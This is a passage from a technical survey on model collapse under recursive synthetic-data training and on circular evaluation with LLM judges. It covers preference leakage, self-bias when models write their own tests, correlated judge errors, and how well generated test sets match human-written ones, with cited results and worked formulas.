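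The best-known experiment with language models is by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), and *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) reanalyses its results. The results cover ten generations of a model, with either none or 10% of the original human text kept in each round. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, rose sharply in the first generation and then levelled off. The size of the rise depended on whether the researchers had kept any human text.

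### Adding fresh human data each round

Fresh human data stop the bell curve from shrinking to nothing. If a share h of each round's samples comes from the true curve and the rest from the latest model, whose variance is V, the next variance is on average

(1 − 1/n)(hσ² + (1 − h)V),

ignoring any drift of the mean. The variance stops changing when this equals V, which gives

V = σ² m / (m + 1), where m = (n − 1)h.

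Since m is roughly the number of fresh human samples per round, that number matters more than their share of the mix. The drift of the mean helps a little, because combining human and synthetic samples with different means makes the data more spread out.

| Fresh human samples in each 100 | Variance left, ignoring drift | Variance left, with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 66% |
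| 10 | 91% | 95% |
| 50 | 98% | 99% |

Keeping most of the variance doesn't mean that the model is accurate. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analyse a simple language model that estimates how often each word follows a given context. Let R₀ be the expected squared error of the first model, which learns only from human data. If every later round has n samples, the error in round t is

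Rₜ = R₀ + (1 − 1/n)(1 − h)² Rₜ₋₁.

With n = 100, the error settles at about five times R₀ if 10% of the data is fresh human data, at 1.3 times R₀ if 50% is, and at 100 times R₀ if none is. No model in such a loop beats the first one. To improve on it, the developer has to increase the number of samples over time. If the human share stays constant, any steady, unlimited growth in the number of samples will eventually reduce the error to zero.

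### Replacing or accumulating old data

So far, each round's data has replaced the previous round's. Developers can instead accumulate data by keeping the original human examples and every later batch, and training on all of it.

Keeping earlier data as new data is added limits the damage even without fresh human data. By round t, a new batch of constant size is only about 1/t of the total, so its random errors move the model less and less. The squares of these steps, 1/t², have a finite sum. Bakshi and Chakraborty show that the error stays below about 2.6 times R₀, compared with 100 times R₀ when each batch of 100 replaces the last.

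But accumulation alone does not make the model better. All the information about people in the later batches comes from the first human dataset, so they can't add any. The same paper proves more generally that if the new data carry no new information about the true distribution and the way they were generated is known, any estimate based on them can be matched by one based on the original data.

The researchers also trained a small language model repeatedly on summaries of film plots. Its perplexity rose sharply when each round used only synthetic summaries, and rose slightly or stayed about the same when synthetic summaries accumulated across rounds. Perplexity improved in one of the two set-ups with fresh human summaries, but the paper is inconsistent about which one.

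### How much human data is enough

Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, calculate the best mixture for linear regression with more variables than examples. In each round, the same inputs receive new human labels and synthetic labels from the previous model, and the student learns from a weighted average of the two. If the human labels have weight w, mixing multiplies the part of the long-run error caused by noisy labels by

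(w² + (1 − w)²) / (w(2 − w)).

With human labels alone (w = 1), this is 1. It is lowest at w ≈ 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, where it is also about 0.618. The synthetic labels help because they preserve some of what the model learned from earlier human labels, which the student no longer sees. If w is less than a third, the mixture is worse than using only the latest human labels. In the versions with ridge regression, which discourages extreme coefficients, the best weight on human labels is always at least a half.

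When the developer has only the original human labels and reuses them every round, the best weight on synthetic labels is zero. This is consistent with the successful mixtures with 90% synthetic data, because GPT-3.5 added information that the student lacked. In Garg and colleagues' loop, the previous model's labels add only what it learned from the same source of labels.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, ask how little fresh human data a loop can survive on. They return to the bell curve, but now the data accumulate and nobody knows which samples are human. If hₜ is the human share of the batch in round t, the model converges to the truth exactly when the sum

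Σ hₜ × (size of the new batch / size of all data so far)

grows without limit. Any constant share above zero is enough. The share may even shrink towards zero, but only slowly. With batches of equal size, each new batch is about 1/t of the total, so the sum is roughly Σ hₜ/t. A share of 1/ln t satisfies the condition, while 1/√t shrinks too fast. After a million rounds, the first would still be about 7% and the second only 0.1%.

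Even when training on mixed data converges in theory, it can be too slow to be useful. If more than half of each new batch is human data, the squared error falls about as fast as with human data alone. With a smaller share, it falls in proportion to N⁻²ʰ, where N is the total number of samples and h is the constant human share. Halving the error then takes 32 times as many samples with 10% human data and about 10¹⁵ times as many with 1%. An experiment with an image model broadly followed the theory, except that the model eventually stopped improving when the human share was small.

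Accumulation can even hinder training when fresh human data are plentiful. Bakshi and Chakraborty show that a human share of 1/√t is enough if each batch replaces the last and the batches grow quickly, because the number of human examples still rises. If the batches accumulate instead, errors from early models stay in the data, and the same share fails Turgeman and Tirer's test.

### Filtering with an outside check

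One way to increase the human share is to detect synthetic examples and remove them. If a detector keeps a fraction a of the human examples and mistakenly keeps a fraction b of the synthetic ones, the human share rises from h to

ah / (ah + b(1 − h)).

A detector that keeps 90% of human text and 20% of synthetic text would raise the share of human text from 10% to 33%, but it would discard nearly three quarters of the data. Bakshi and Chakraborty point out that detection gets harder as the model improves, because its output becomes more like human text.

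Checking whether examples are correct, by contrast, can make synthetic data worth keeping. Suppose an assistant handles 60% of simulated returns correctly. If the next model imitates all of them, it will also be right about 60% of the time. Now suppose a program compares each result with the shop's database, and passes 95% of the correct conversations and 10% of the wrong ones. By the same formula, about 93% of the remaining conversations are correct, so the next model can do better than the one that produced its data. The database supplies information that the first model did not have, so the proof about purely synthetic data does not apply. Du and colleagues give this as one reason for the success of STaR, a method that trains a model only on its own solutions that have the right answer.

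The check must not share the generator's mistakes. If the judge model and the assistant both wrongly treat late returns as allowed, the judge will pass wrong refunds at the same rate as correct ones. The share of correct conversations then stays at 60%, however strict the judge is about everything else.

Even a perfect filter can only choose among the examples it receives. Shi and colleagues slowed the decline of their image model by selecting pictures that differed from one another, but this works only while the pool still contains varied pictures. Once a simulator has stopped producing customers who send a photo instead of an order number, no filter can restore them. The developer needs new conversations with real customers, or at least the old ones.

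## How evaluation becomes circular

A judge model that shares the generator's mistakes lets bad examples into the training data. If a similar model then tests the student, the score will not reveal the problem. The chain from data to score looks like this:

generator → training data → student → answers to test tasks → judge model → score

An evaluation also needs test tasks and often an answer key. People can supply these, or a model can write the tasks in advance or improvise them as a simulated user. Evaluation becomes circular when one model or two models from the same family do two of these jobs.

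| Jobs that overlap | Resulting error |
|---|---|
| Generator and test writer | The test omits whatever the training data omitted |
| Generator and simulated user in the test | The student meets the partner it practised with |
| Generator and writer of the answer key | The student has learned the key's mistakes, which count as correct |
| Generator and judge | The judge rewards a style that the student learned from it |
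| Tested model and test writer | The tasks suit the model's own strengths |
| Tested model and judge | The model prefers its own answers |

Most of these errors raise the score. They do little harm when a developer compares two students that learned from the same generator, because both scores rise by about the same amount. They do more harm when the students learned from different generators and only one of those generators is related to the judge.

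### An invented example

Suppose two shop assistants, A and B, are equally good. Model G wrote A's training data and model H wrote B's. Both assistants answer the same 100 customers, and people who compare the answers find A's clearly better in 30 cases, B's clearly better in 30, and no difference in 40. These numbers are invented.

| Judge | Clear cases, A–B | Even cases, A–B | Total, A–B |
|---|---|---|---|
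| People, tossing a coin for even cases | 30–30 | 20–20 | 50–50 |
| Model G | 30–30 | 30–10 | 60–40 |
| Model H | 30–30 | 10–30 | 40–60 |

A wins by 20 points when G is the judge, and B wins by 20 points when H is the judge. Both judges get every clear case right, so a developer who checks only those cases will find nothing to correct. The bias comes entirely from cases where a preference for something like bullet points is enough to decide the winner.

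### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this bias its name. It occurs when a judge scores a student too highly because the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. The student picks up the generator's style, format or wording, and the judge gives higher scores to text with those features. The judge and generator are related if they are the same model, if one learned from the other or from its output, or if they belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do.

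In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two small models on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the fine-tuned models against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Each synthetic dataset came from a single model, with no simulated agents.

Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student trained on model i's answers, and let A(i, j) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score is

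PLS(i, j) = ½ [ (W(i, i) − A(i, j)) / A(i, j) + (W(j, j) − A(j, i)) / A(j, i) ].

In the invented example, each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, so the score is 20%.

| Two generators, also the judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
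| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could still have been biased despite their scores near zero, because the formula measures disagreement between two judges and also gives zero if both favour the same student equally. A separate test compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs in which one answer came from a related student such as Vicuna, an early chat model trained on ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 points higher when people preferred the other answer than when they preferred the related student's.

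The remaining experiments used Mistral models trained on outputs from GPT-4o and Gemini. The score depended heavily on how closely the generator and the judge were related.

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

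In the second row, a student of the judge wrote the data for a new student, and the bias remained almost as strong despite the extra step. This result is the most troubling for developers because those who train on an open model's output may not know which models it learned from.

The training method also affected the score, which fell to 5.2% when the generator only chose between pairs of answers for preference tuning. To vary the generator's share of the data, Li and colleagues replaced part of its output with human-written examples or with answers from many other models. Leakage rose steadily with the generator's share, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

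Leakage is hard for judges to detect. When asked to recognise their own students' answers, the three judges were right 30 to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet a small BERT classifier identified which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, against 33% by chance, so the students do have recognisable styles. When another model paraphrased the answers to remove those styles, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, but paraphrasing did not reduce the bias on the pairs with human verdicts.

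A newer study, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), did not find such a bias. It trained two small models to coach people in dental hygiene, using data generated by Claude. If leakage grows with the amount of such data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 should have become more generous relative to GPT-6.1 Sol as the training set grew from 1,000 examples to full size. No measure showed this for both small models. But 1,000 examples may be enough to teach a small model Claude's style, in which case the bias would already have been present at that size.

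Leakage can also work against a new dataset. Arena-Hard usually uses a GPT model as the judge. If the MATRIX-Gen experiments did too, the judge would have favoured the student models trained on WildChat's GPT replies, so leakage could not explain MATRIX-Gen's lead.

### Models that write their own tests

A model that writes a test can gain an unfair advantage even if a neutral judge scores the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated this advantage from the bias in judging. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translate texts from languages with little online material, such as Bemba and Aymara, into English. The bias of a model is

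its average rank under its own test − its average rank under the other two models' tests.

Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means the model favours itself. To isolate the effect of test writing, the researchers had the models write 200 texts per language and scored the translations with MetricX, a separate program for rating translations. To isolate the effect of judging, they used texts written by people.

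| What the model does | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges the answers | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When a model both wrote the test and judged the answers, it ranked itself first on average. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, since models showed more bias when they did both than when they only wrote the test. Claude Opus 4's results fit this conclusion well, but GPT-4.1 showed more bias when it only judged than when it did both. The judging figures come from a separate breakdown, so small differences between rows mean little.

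The advantage models gain from writing the test seems to come from poor, repetitive text. In 22.3% of Gemini's source texts, the same four-word sequences recurred at least ten times, and models translated their own garbled texts better than rival models did. Keeping only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the bias for all three models. In a similar experiment with open-ended chat prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias in English or Korean, while GPT-4.1 still favoured itself by about 0.2.

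This is fairly reassuring for a developer who generates customer requests in English. But the method uses the other models' rankings as the correct answer, so it cannot detect a mistake that all three share.

### Measuring self-bias against human benchmarks

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, compared generated tests with human-annotated ones. Because tests differ in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. The self-bias is

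relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human-annotated test.

Seven models wrote tests in mathematics and language understanding. The researchers compared the mathematics tests with MATH and the language understanding tests with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The average bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A bias of 0.103 means that a model's score rose by about a tenth of the average model's score when it wrote the test itself.

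The researchers then isolated three possible causes. To isolate style, they had the model reword human questions. For subject matter, they had it write the questions but not the answers. For wrong labels, they had it write the answer key to human questions.

| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Subject matter | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |

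Wrong answer keys matter far more than the other two. Suppose the correct answer to a question is A, but a model answers B 80% of the time and A 20% of the time, so its true accuracy is 20%. If the model also writes the answer key, its expected score is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, because it usually gives the same wrong answer both times. Yuan and colleagues prove that models in a group, on average, agree with their own labels at least as often as with labels from the whole group. The figures for subject matter are less certain because they rely on OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human annotators.

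SILENCER, their remedy, uses several models to generate tests. The models pool their topic lists, reword one another's questions and reconsider each answer after receiving the others' answers. The system then merges the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the merged test.

| Mathematics test | Self-bias | Correlation with the human test |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 |
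| One generator, after the three corrections | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| Several corrected tests, merged equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| Full method with weights | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Most of the reduction comes from merging. Part of that effect is dilution, since a model that wrote a seventh of the questions can benefit from only that seventh. The weights also reward agreement among the generators, so the method may reinforce an error that most of them share. The corrections raised the accuracy of the answer keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini.

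The models may have seen the human benchmarks during training. Memorised answers inflate a model's score on the human test, which hides its self-bias. Some models did relatively worse on nearly all generated tests than on the human ones, and a statistical check for contamination flagged two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. However, the check infers contamination from unexpectedly good results on the human test compared with the generated ones, which could also occur if the generated tests left out something that these models do well.

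Contamination distorts the figures for individual models but not the averages of 0.103 and 0.058. The seven tested models were also the reference models, so their relative scores on the human test average exactly 1 regardless of what they have memorised.

### Judging one's relatives

An obvious remedy is to choose a judge from another model family, because current models tend to favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. Because the answer is the same in both rankings, its quality cannot explain the difference.

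The bias was about half as large (0.53 to 0.62 positions) when the models judged conversations with simulated patients. A Mistral model from outside the tested families always played the patient, so Ansari and colleagues did not test what happens when the simulated patient is also related to the judge.

Judges also favor answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of older open models judged one another, and no model judged its own answers. A model's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from judges in other families. Adjusting for human verdicts did not shrink the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it, since a judge assigned each token of text from its own family about twice the probability it assigned to other text, and adjusting for this reduced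 the effect by 61%.

*CoEval* (2026) excludes judges made by the tested model's own vendor, which prevents direct favouritism within a model family. This rule does not by itself stop preference leakage, because a GPT judge could still score a Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's answers.

### Why different families share errors

A judge from a different model family than the generator and the student may still make the same mistakes as they do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies developed them.

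A judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, and may reject a correct one that it would have missed. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones, which can change a ranking. In Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. When the two judged models took the same questions as a multiple-choice test with a key, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Judges favored any model that made mistakes similar to their own, even one from another family, and this preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

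Developers often use a panel of judges in the hope that individual errors will cancel out. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.39 no number of judges is worth more than 2.6. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 judge set-ups for labelling online products, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, to judges choosing the better of two answers.

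| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

A panel with a low number in the last column can still be accurate. The three leading models in the bottom row were right 93% of the time by majority vote. But agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it seems. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Some questions are hard for every judge, but their difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

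Findings differ on how much it helps to use judges from different model families. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different companies. Pairing a leading model with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07. However, small judges make more mistakes, and the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models.

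Models also make similar errors on tasks other than judging. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. Shared training data is a likely cause. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses separate judges to avoid leakage, but acknowledges that two of its models, Yi-1.5 and Llama 3, probably learned from much of the same web text.

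### When the judge's signal enters the system

A system can also absorb the judge's preferences without any training. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with 60 search systems from a 2024 competition. People and a language-model evaluator called Umbrela had both graded the relevance of the documents these systems retrieved. The two sets of grades ranked the systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings. The two rankings disagreed about which system was better in 8% of pairs.

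The researchers then re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's grades and evaluated the systems again.

| Systems | Kendall's tau | Pairs in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 8% |
| Re-sorted with Umbrela | 0.63 | 18% |

Among the top 20 re-sorted systems, tau was only 0.44. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's grades, which suggests near-perfect search, but the same systems scored only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades.

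Re-sorting also improved the results when people judged them, so the developers of these systems would have been right to use Umbrela for sorting, but not to keep using it as the measure. The experiment is an extreme case because the same grades both sorted and scored the documents. A milder version of the problem occurs whenever a judge model filters simulated conversations or supplies the training reward, and later scores the student model. Similarly, an assistant that does well only with the simulated user it trained with has adapted to its test.

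Evaluation can remain circular even when people are involved. Dietz and colleagues point to experiments in which assessors who saw a model's answer before giving their own tended to conform to it, even when it was plainly wrong.

### Where a program can check the answer

Automated grading is much easier to justify when a task has a definite answer. In the preference leakage experiments, mathematical questions showed the least bias, while writing and programming questions showed more. A judge's preference for bullet points has little effect if it only has to decide whether "0.5" matches "½" in the answer key. Often no judge is needed, as with τ-bench's database check. Such checks are also cheap enough to run on every answer, which human grading rarely is.

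A mechanical check is only as reliable as its answer key, and SILENCER's results show how much a model gains from writing that key itself. Dietz and colleagues describe how the design company Canva avoids this problem when it tests its search engine. A model first invents a document that a user wants to find again, then similar and dissimilar documents, and finally the queries the user might type, so the right answer is known before the search begins. Statistics about real users shape the documents and queries, and the search engine itself contains no language model. Canva later tests promising changes with real users.

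The same order would work for the jacket return. A developer can fix the purchase date and the shop's refund rule, have a program calculate whether a refund is due, and have a model write only the customer's messages. The answer key will then be right even if the model gets the rule wrong.

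## Whether generated test sets agree with human-written ones

Even with a correct answer key and an unrelated judge, the questions in a generated test may be easier than the ones people would write, or different from them. If every simulated customer states the purchase date in the first message, the refund rule is easy to apply, and an assistant could score 95% on the test but do much worse with the shop's real customers.

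How much a disagreement between generated and human-written test sets matters depends on what the developer wants to know. An item is valid if it meets the test's specification and has the right answer. Its difficulty is how often models get it wrong. Rank agreement means that the whole test puts models in the same order as a human-written one. A generated test that raises every model's score by 15 points is easier than the human-written test but ranks the models identically.

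### Valid questions that are easier

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two human-written reading tests, DROP and CondaQA. DROP questions require arithmetic or counting with figures from a passage. CondaQA questions are about what follows from a negated statement. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions, but not his guitar or car. In an edited version, the guitar burns too, and the question is whether the man could still play it.

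The instructions given to human annotators worked poorly as prompts, so the researchers broke the task into steps, generated eight questions per passage and filtered them with further model calls. In samples of about 100, one of the researchers then judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. Sixteen language researchers were stricter, but they rated 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. The human annotators had apparently followed the guidelines less closely.

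Generating the questions cost orders of magnitude less than crowdsourcing them. But the team paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers to find out which generated questions had a clear answer, so a developer who wants the same check saves much less.

The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and F1 for DROP, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
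|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by 0.4 to 14.3 points on CondaQA and 16.6 to 24.1 on DROP. The DROP gap is probably exaggerated, because the human sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 83.1 on a larger sample of 1,000 human-written DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. Gill and colleagues found no such problem with the CondaQA sample.

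### Rank correlation with five models

Kendall's tau compares models in pairs, and five models make ten pairs. If C pairs have the same order in both tests and D have the opposite order,

τ = (C − D) / 10.

Spearman's correlation uses the difference dᵢ between each model's two ranks. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlations τ and ρ are both 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On DROP, the generated and human-written tests both ranked o3-mini first, followed by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen and Llama. Both correlations are therefore 1, even though the generated questions were about 20 points easier.

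On CondaQA, the human test ranks Llama first and GPT-4o last, while the generated test ranks GPT-4o first and Llama third. The two tests agree on the order of only four of the ten model pairs, so Kendall's τ = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. The rank differences are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 4, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 × 26/120 = −0.3. The generated questions were closer in difficulty to the human ones on CondaQA than on DROP, but they did not preserve the human test's ranking.

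Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests are unreliable even for comparing models. Their evidence is weaker than a negative correlation suggests, because the generated CondaQA scores come from only 59 questions. Each score therefore has a standard error of about five points, and the first and last models are eight points apart. Two human-written tests of that size might also give conflicting results.

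Five models are also too few for a precise correlation. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking lowers τ from 1 to 0.8, and a random order reaches at least 0.6 about 12% of the time. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search systems, follows a convention that treats rankings as equivalent when τ is at least 0.9 and as noticeably different when it is below 0.8. With five models, only identical rankings meet the 0.9 threshold.

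### Systems that search documents

Many company assistants search a collection of documents and pass the best passages to a language model, which writes the answer. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested whether such systems can be ranked correctly using generated questions. They used two public datasets and two from the software company Pega, each with 94 to 100 questions from people and 100 that GPT-4o wrote from the documents. For the Pega datasets, experts had corrected a model's answers to real users' questions.

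The first experiment compared four systems that used the same language model but different search settings. The search returned one passage, up to five, up to ten, or always ten however poor the match. The average τ between the rankings from the human-written and generated test sets was 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU. It was 0.67 with ROUGE, another measure of shared wording, and also with similarity of meaning. These are good results, since with four systems, a single pair in the opposite order gives a τ of 0.67. They may also have been easy to achieve, because retrieving more text generally helped on both kinds of questions.

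The generated and human-written tests barely agreed on one measure, context precision, which checks whether the most useful passages come first (average τ = 0.08). The top passage was usually enough to answer a generated question, but human-written questions often needed several. A developer who relied on this measure and the generated test could conclude that one passage is enough.

The second experiment kept the search settings fixed and varied the language model among GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. Agreement was now erratic. Several values of τ were low or negative, and a negative value means that the generated test partly reversed the human ranking. Van Elburg and colleagues suspect that different models' writing styles suit different kinds of questions, and that GPT-4o may have had an advantage on questions it had generated. They did not test any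 of the correlations for significance because they had so few systems.

Generated test sets are not always reliable for comparing search settings either. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) tested a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology with 1,851 generated questions and 322 that students supplied in a survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words. The students' questions averaged 6.8, and some consisted only of "Timetable?".

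| Search method | Right page in top five, generated (%) | Right page in top five, students (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, by meaning | 82.0 | 52.7 | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, by meaning | 84.9 | 54.5 | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, by meaning and keywords | 89.6 | 52.7 | 2.70 |

A long question gives keyword search more words to match. On the generated test, it seems to improve results enough to justify the extra second, but it didn't improve results on the students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik call this an inverted ranking, which is a little strong because the top two methods differ by only three of the students' 165 questions. Returning the five most popular pages for every question would also have scored 54.5%.

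No single page answered the other 157 student questions. They were too vague or needed personal or current information, so the chatbot should have asked for details, refused or referred the student to a person. The generated test contained no such questions, because the generator wrote every question from an existing page.

Having a model label documents may be safer than having it write the questions. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), a model replaced only the documents' relevance labels, and the resulting rankings of search systems agreed with the original rankings at τ = 0.90 to 0.93.

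### Questions grounded in documents

The best results for generated questions come from *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025). Their method splits a document into sections and has a model list the topics in each one. For each topic, the model writes a question, an answer and a justification. They applied the method to passages from 12 datasets that already had human-written questions, then compared how 13 models did on the generated and human-written questions.

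The accuracy correlation in the table measures how closely scores on the generated and human-written test sets follow a straight line. It uses each model's score on each dataset, while the rank correlation (Spearman's) uses averages over all the datasets.

| Question writer | Accuracy correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
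| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Five models mixed | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

A correlation of 0.92 across 13 models is much stronger evidence than a perfect match in the ranking of four or five. But the "human" questions were partly synthetic. For all but one dataset, Llama 4 Maverick had reworded them to make sense without the passage and written any missing wrong options. The questions it generated also gave the highest rank correlation. Using other models for the rewording made little difference, so this overlap probably explains only a small part of the result.

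The researchers also used free textbooks to recreate six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a human-curated test, without copying its questions or topics. The rank correlation between the two tests was still 0.83. The researchers checked 120 of the generated questions and found 111 completely correct.

GPT-4.1 mini's questions failed because they were too easy. Nearly every model scored close to 100%, which made it hard to tell better models from worse ones. The questions were also very long, and the extra detail probably helped models recall the answer. The effect of length depends on whether the added words complicate the question or give hints. The human CondaQA questions were longer than the generated ones (27 words against 18), but they were also harder.

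### Why some rankings survive

Majurski and Matuszek compared models ranging from 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, which differ so much in ability that almost any sensible test would put most of them in the right order. If two models would truly get 80% and 60% of all possible questions right, and each answers 100 questions with independent errors, the better one will almost always score higher. If the true scores are 80% and 77%, it will score higher only about 70% of the time, even if people wrote the test.

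In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents based on strong models up to 16 hours to build cheap substitutes, of about 50 tasks each, for two expensive human-made tests. The tests were SWE-bench Verified, with 500 real software repairs, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89 command-line jobs. The agents received the scores and work records of seven models, and the researchers kept three other models hidden until the end.

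The best substitute for Terminal-Bench ordered 68.9% of model pairs correctly and the best one for SWE-bench 61.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Without ties, these shares correspond to τ of only 0.38 and 0.24. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench ordered 70% of the pairs of known models correctly, but only 3 of the 22 pairs that included a hidden one. This substitute fitted the ranking of the known models without measuring the ability behind it. The comparison is demanding because the substitutes replace long jobs with short tasks, but developers want the saving that this brings.

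Answer format also seems to matter. Most question writers preserved rankings better with multiple choice than with open answers, and the document-search systems became hard to rank once different language models wrote the replies. Open answers leave more room for style to affect the score.

### Testing the tests for tool-using agents

Tests for assistants that use tools are harder to check because each item includes a whole trajectory. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, compare generated trajectories with real ones using four categories of metrics:

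- **Instructions and responses:** whether the requests and replies resemble the real ones in content, length and order.
- **Tool calls:** whether the same tools appear about as often and in similar sequences.
- **Final outputs:** whether the results resemble the real ones and cover their range.
- **Downstream evaluation:** whether assistants achieve similar success rates and rankings on both sets.

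They also measure diversity, and a judge model checks whether the tool calls and outputs fulfil the request.

To test these metrics, the researchers treated existing benchmarks as the "real" data and deliberately damaged them. The results below are for T1, which has 225 conversations about tourist attractions.

| Damage | Metrics that revealed it | Metrics that missed it |
|---|---|---|
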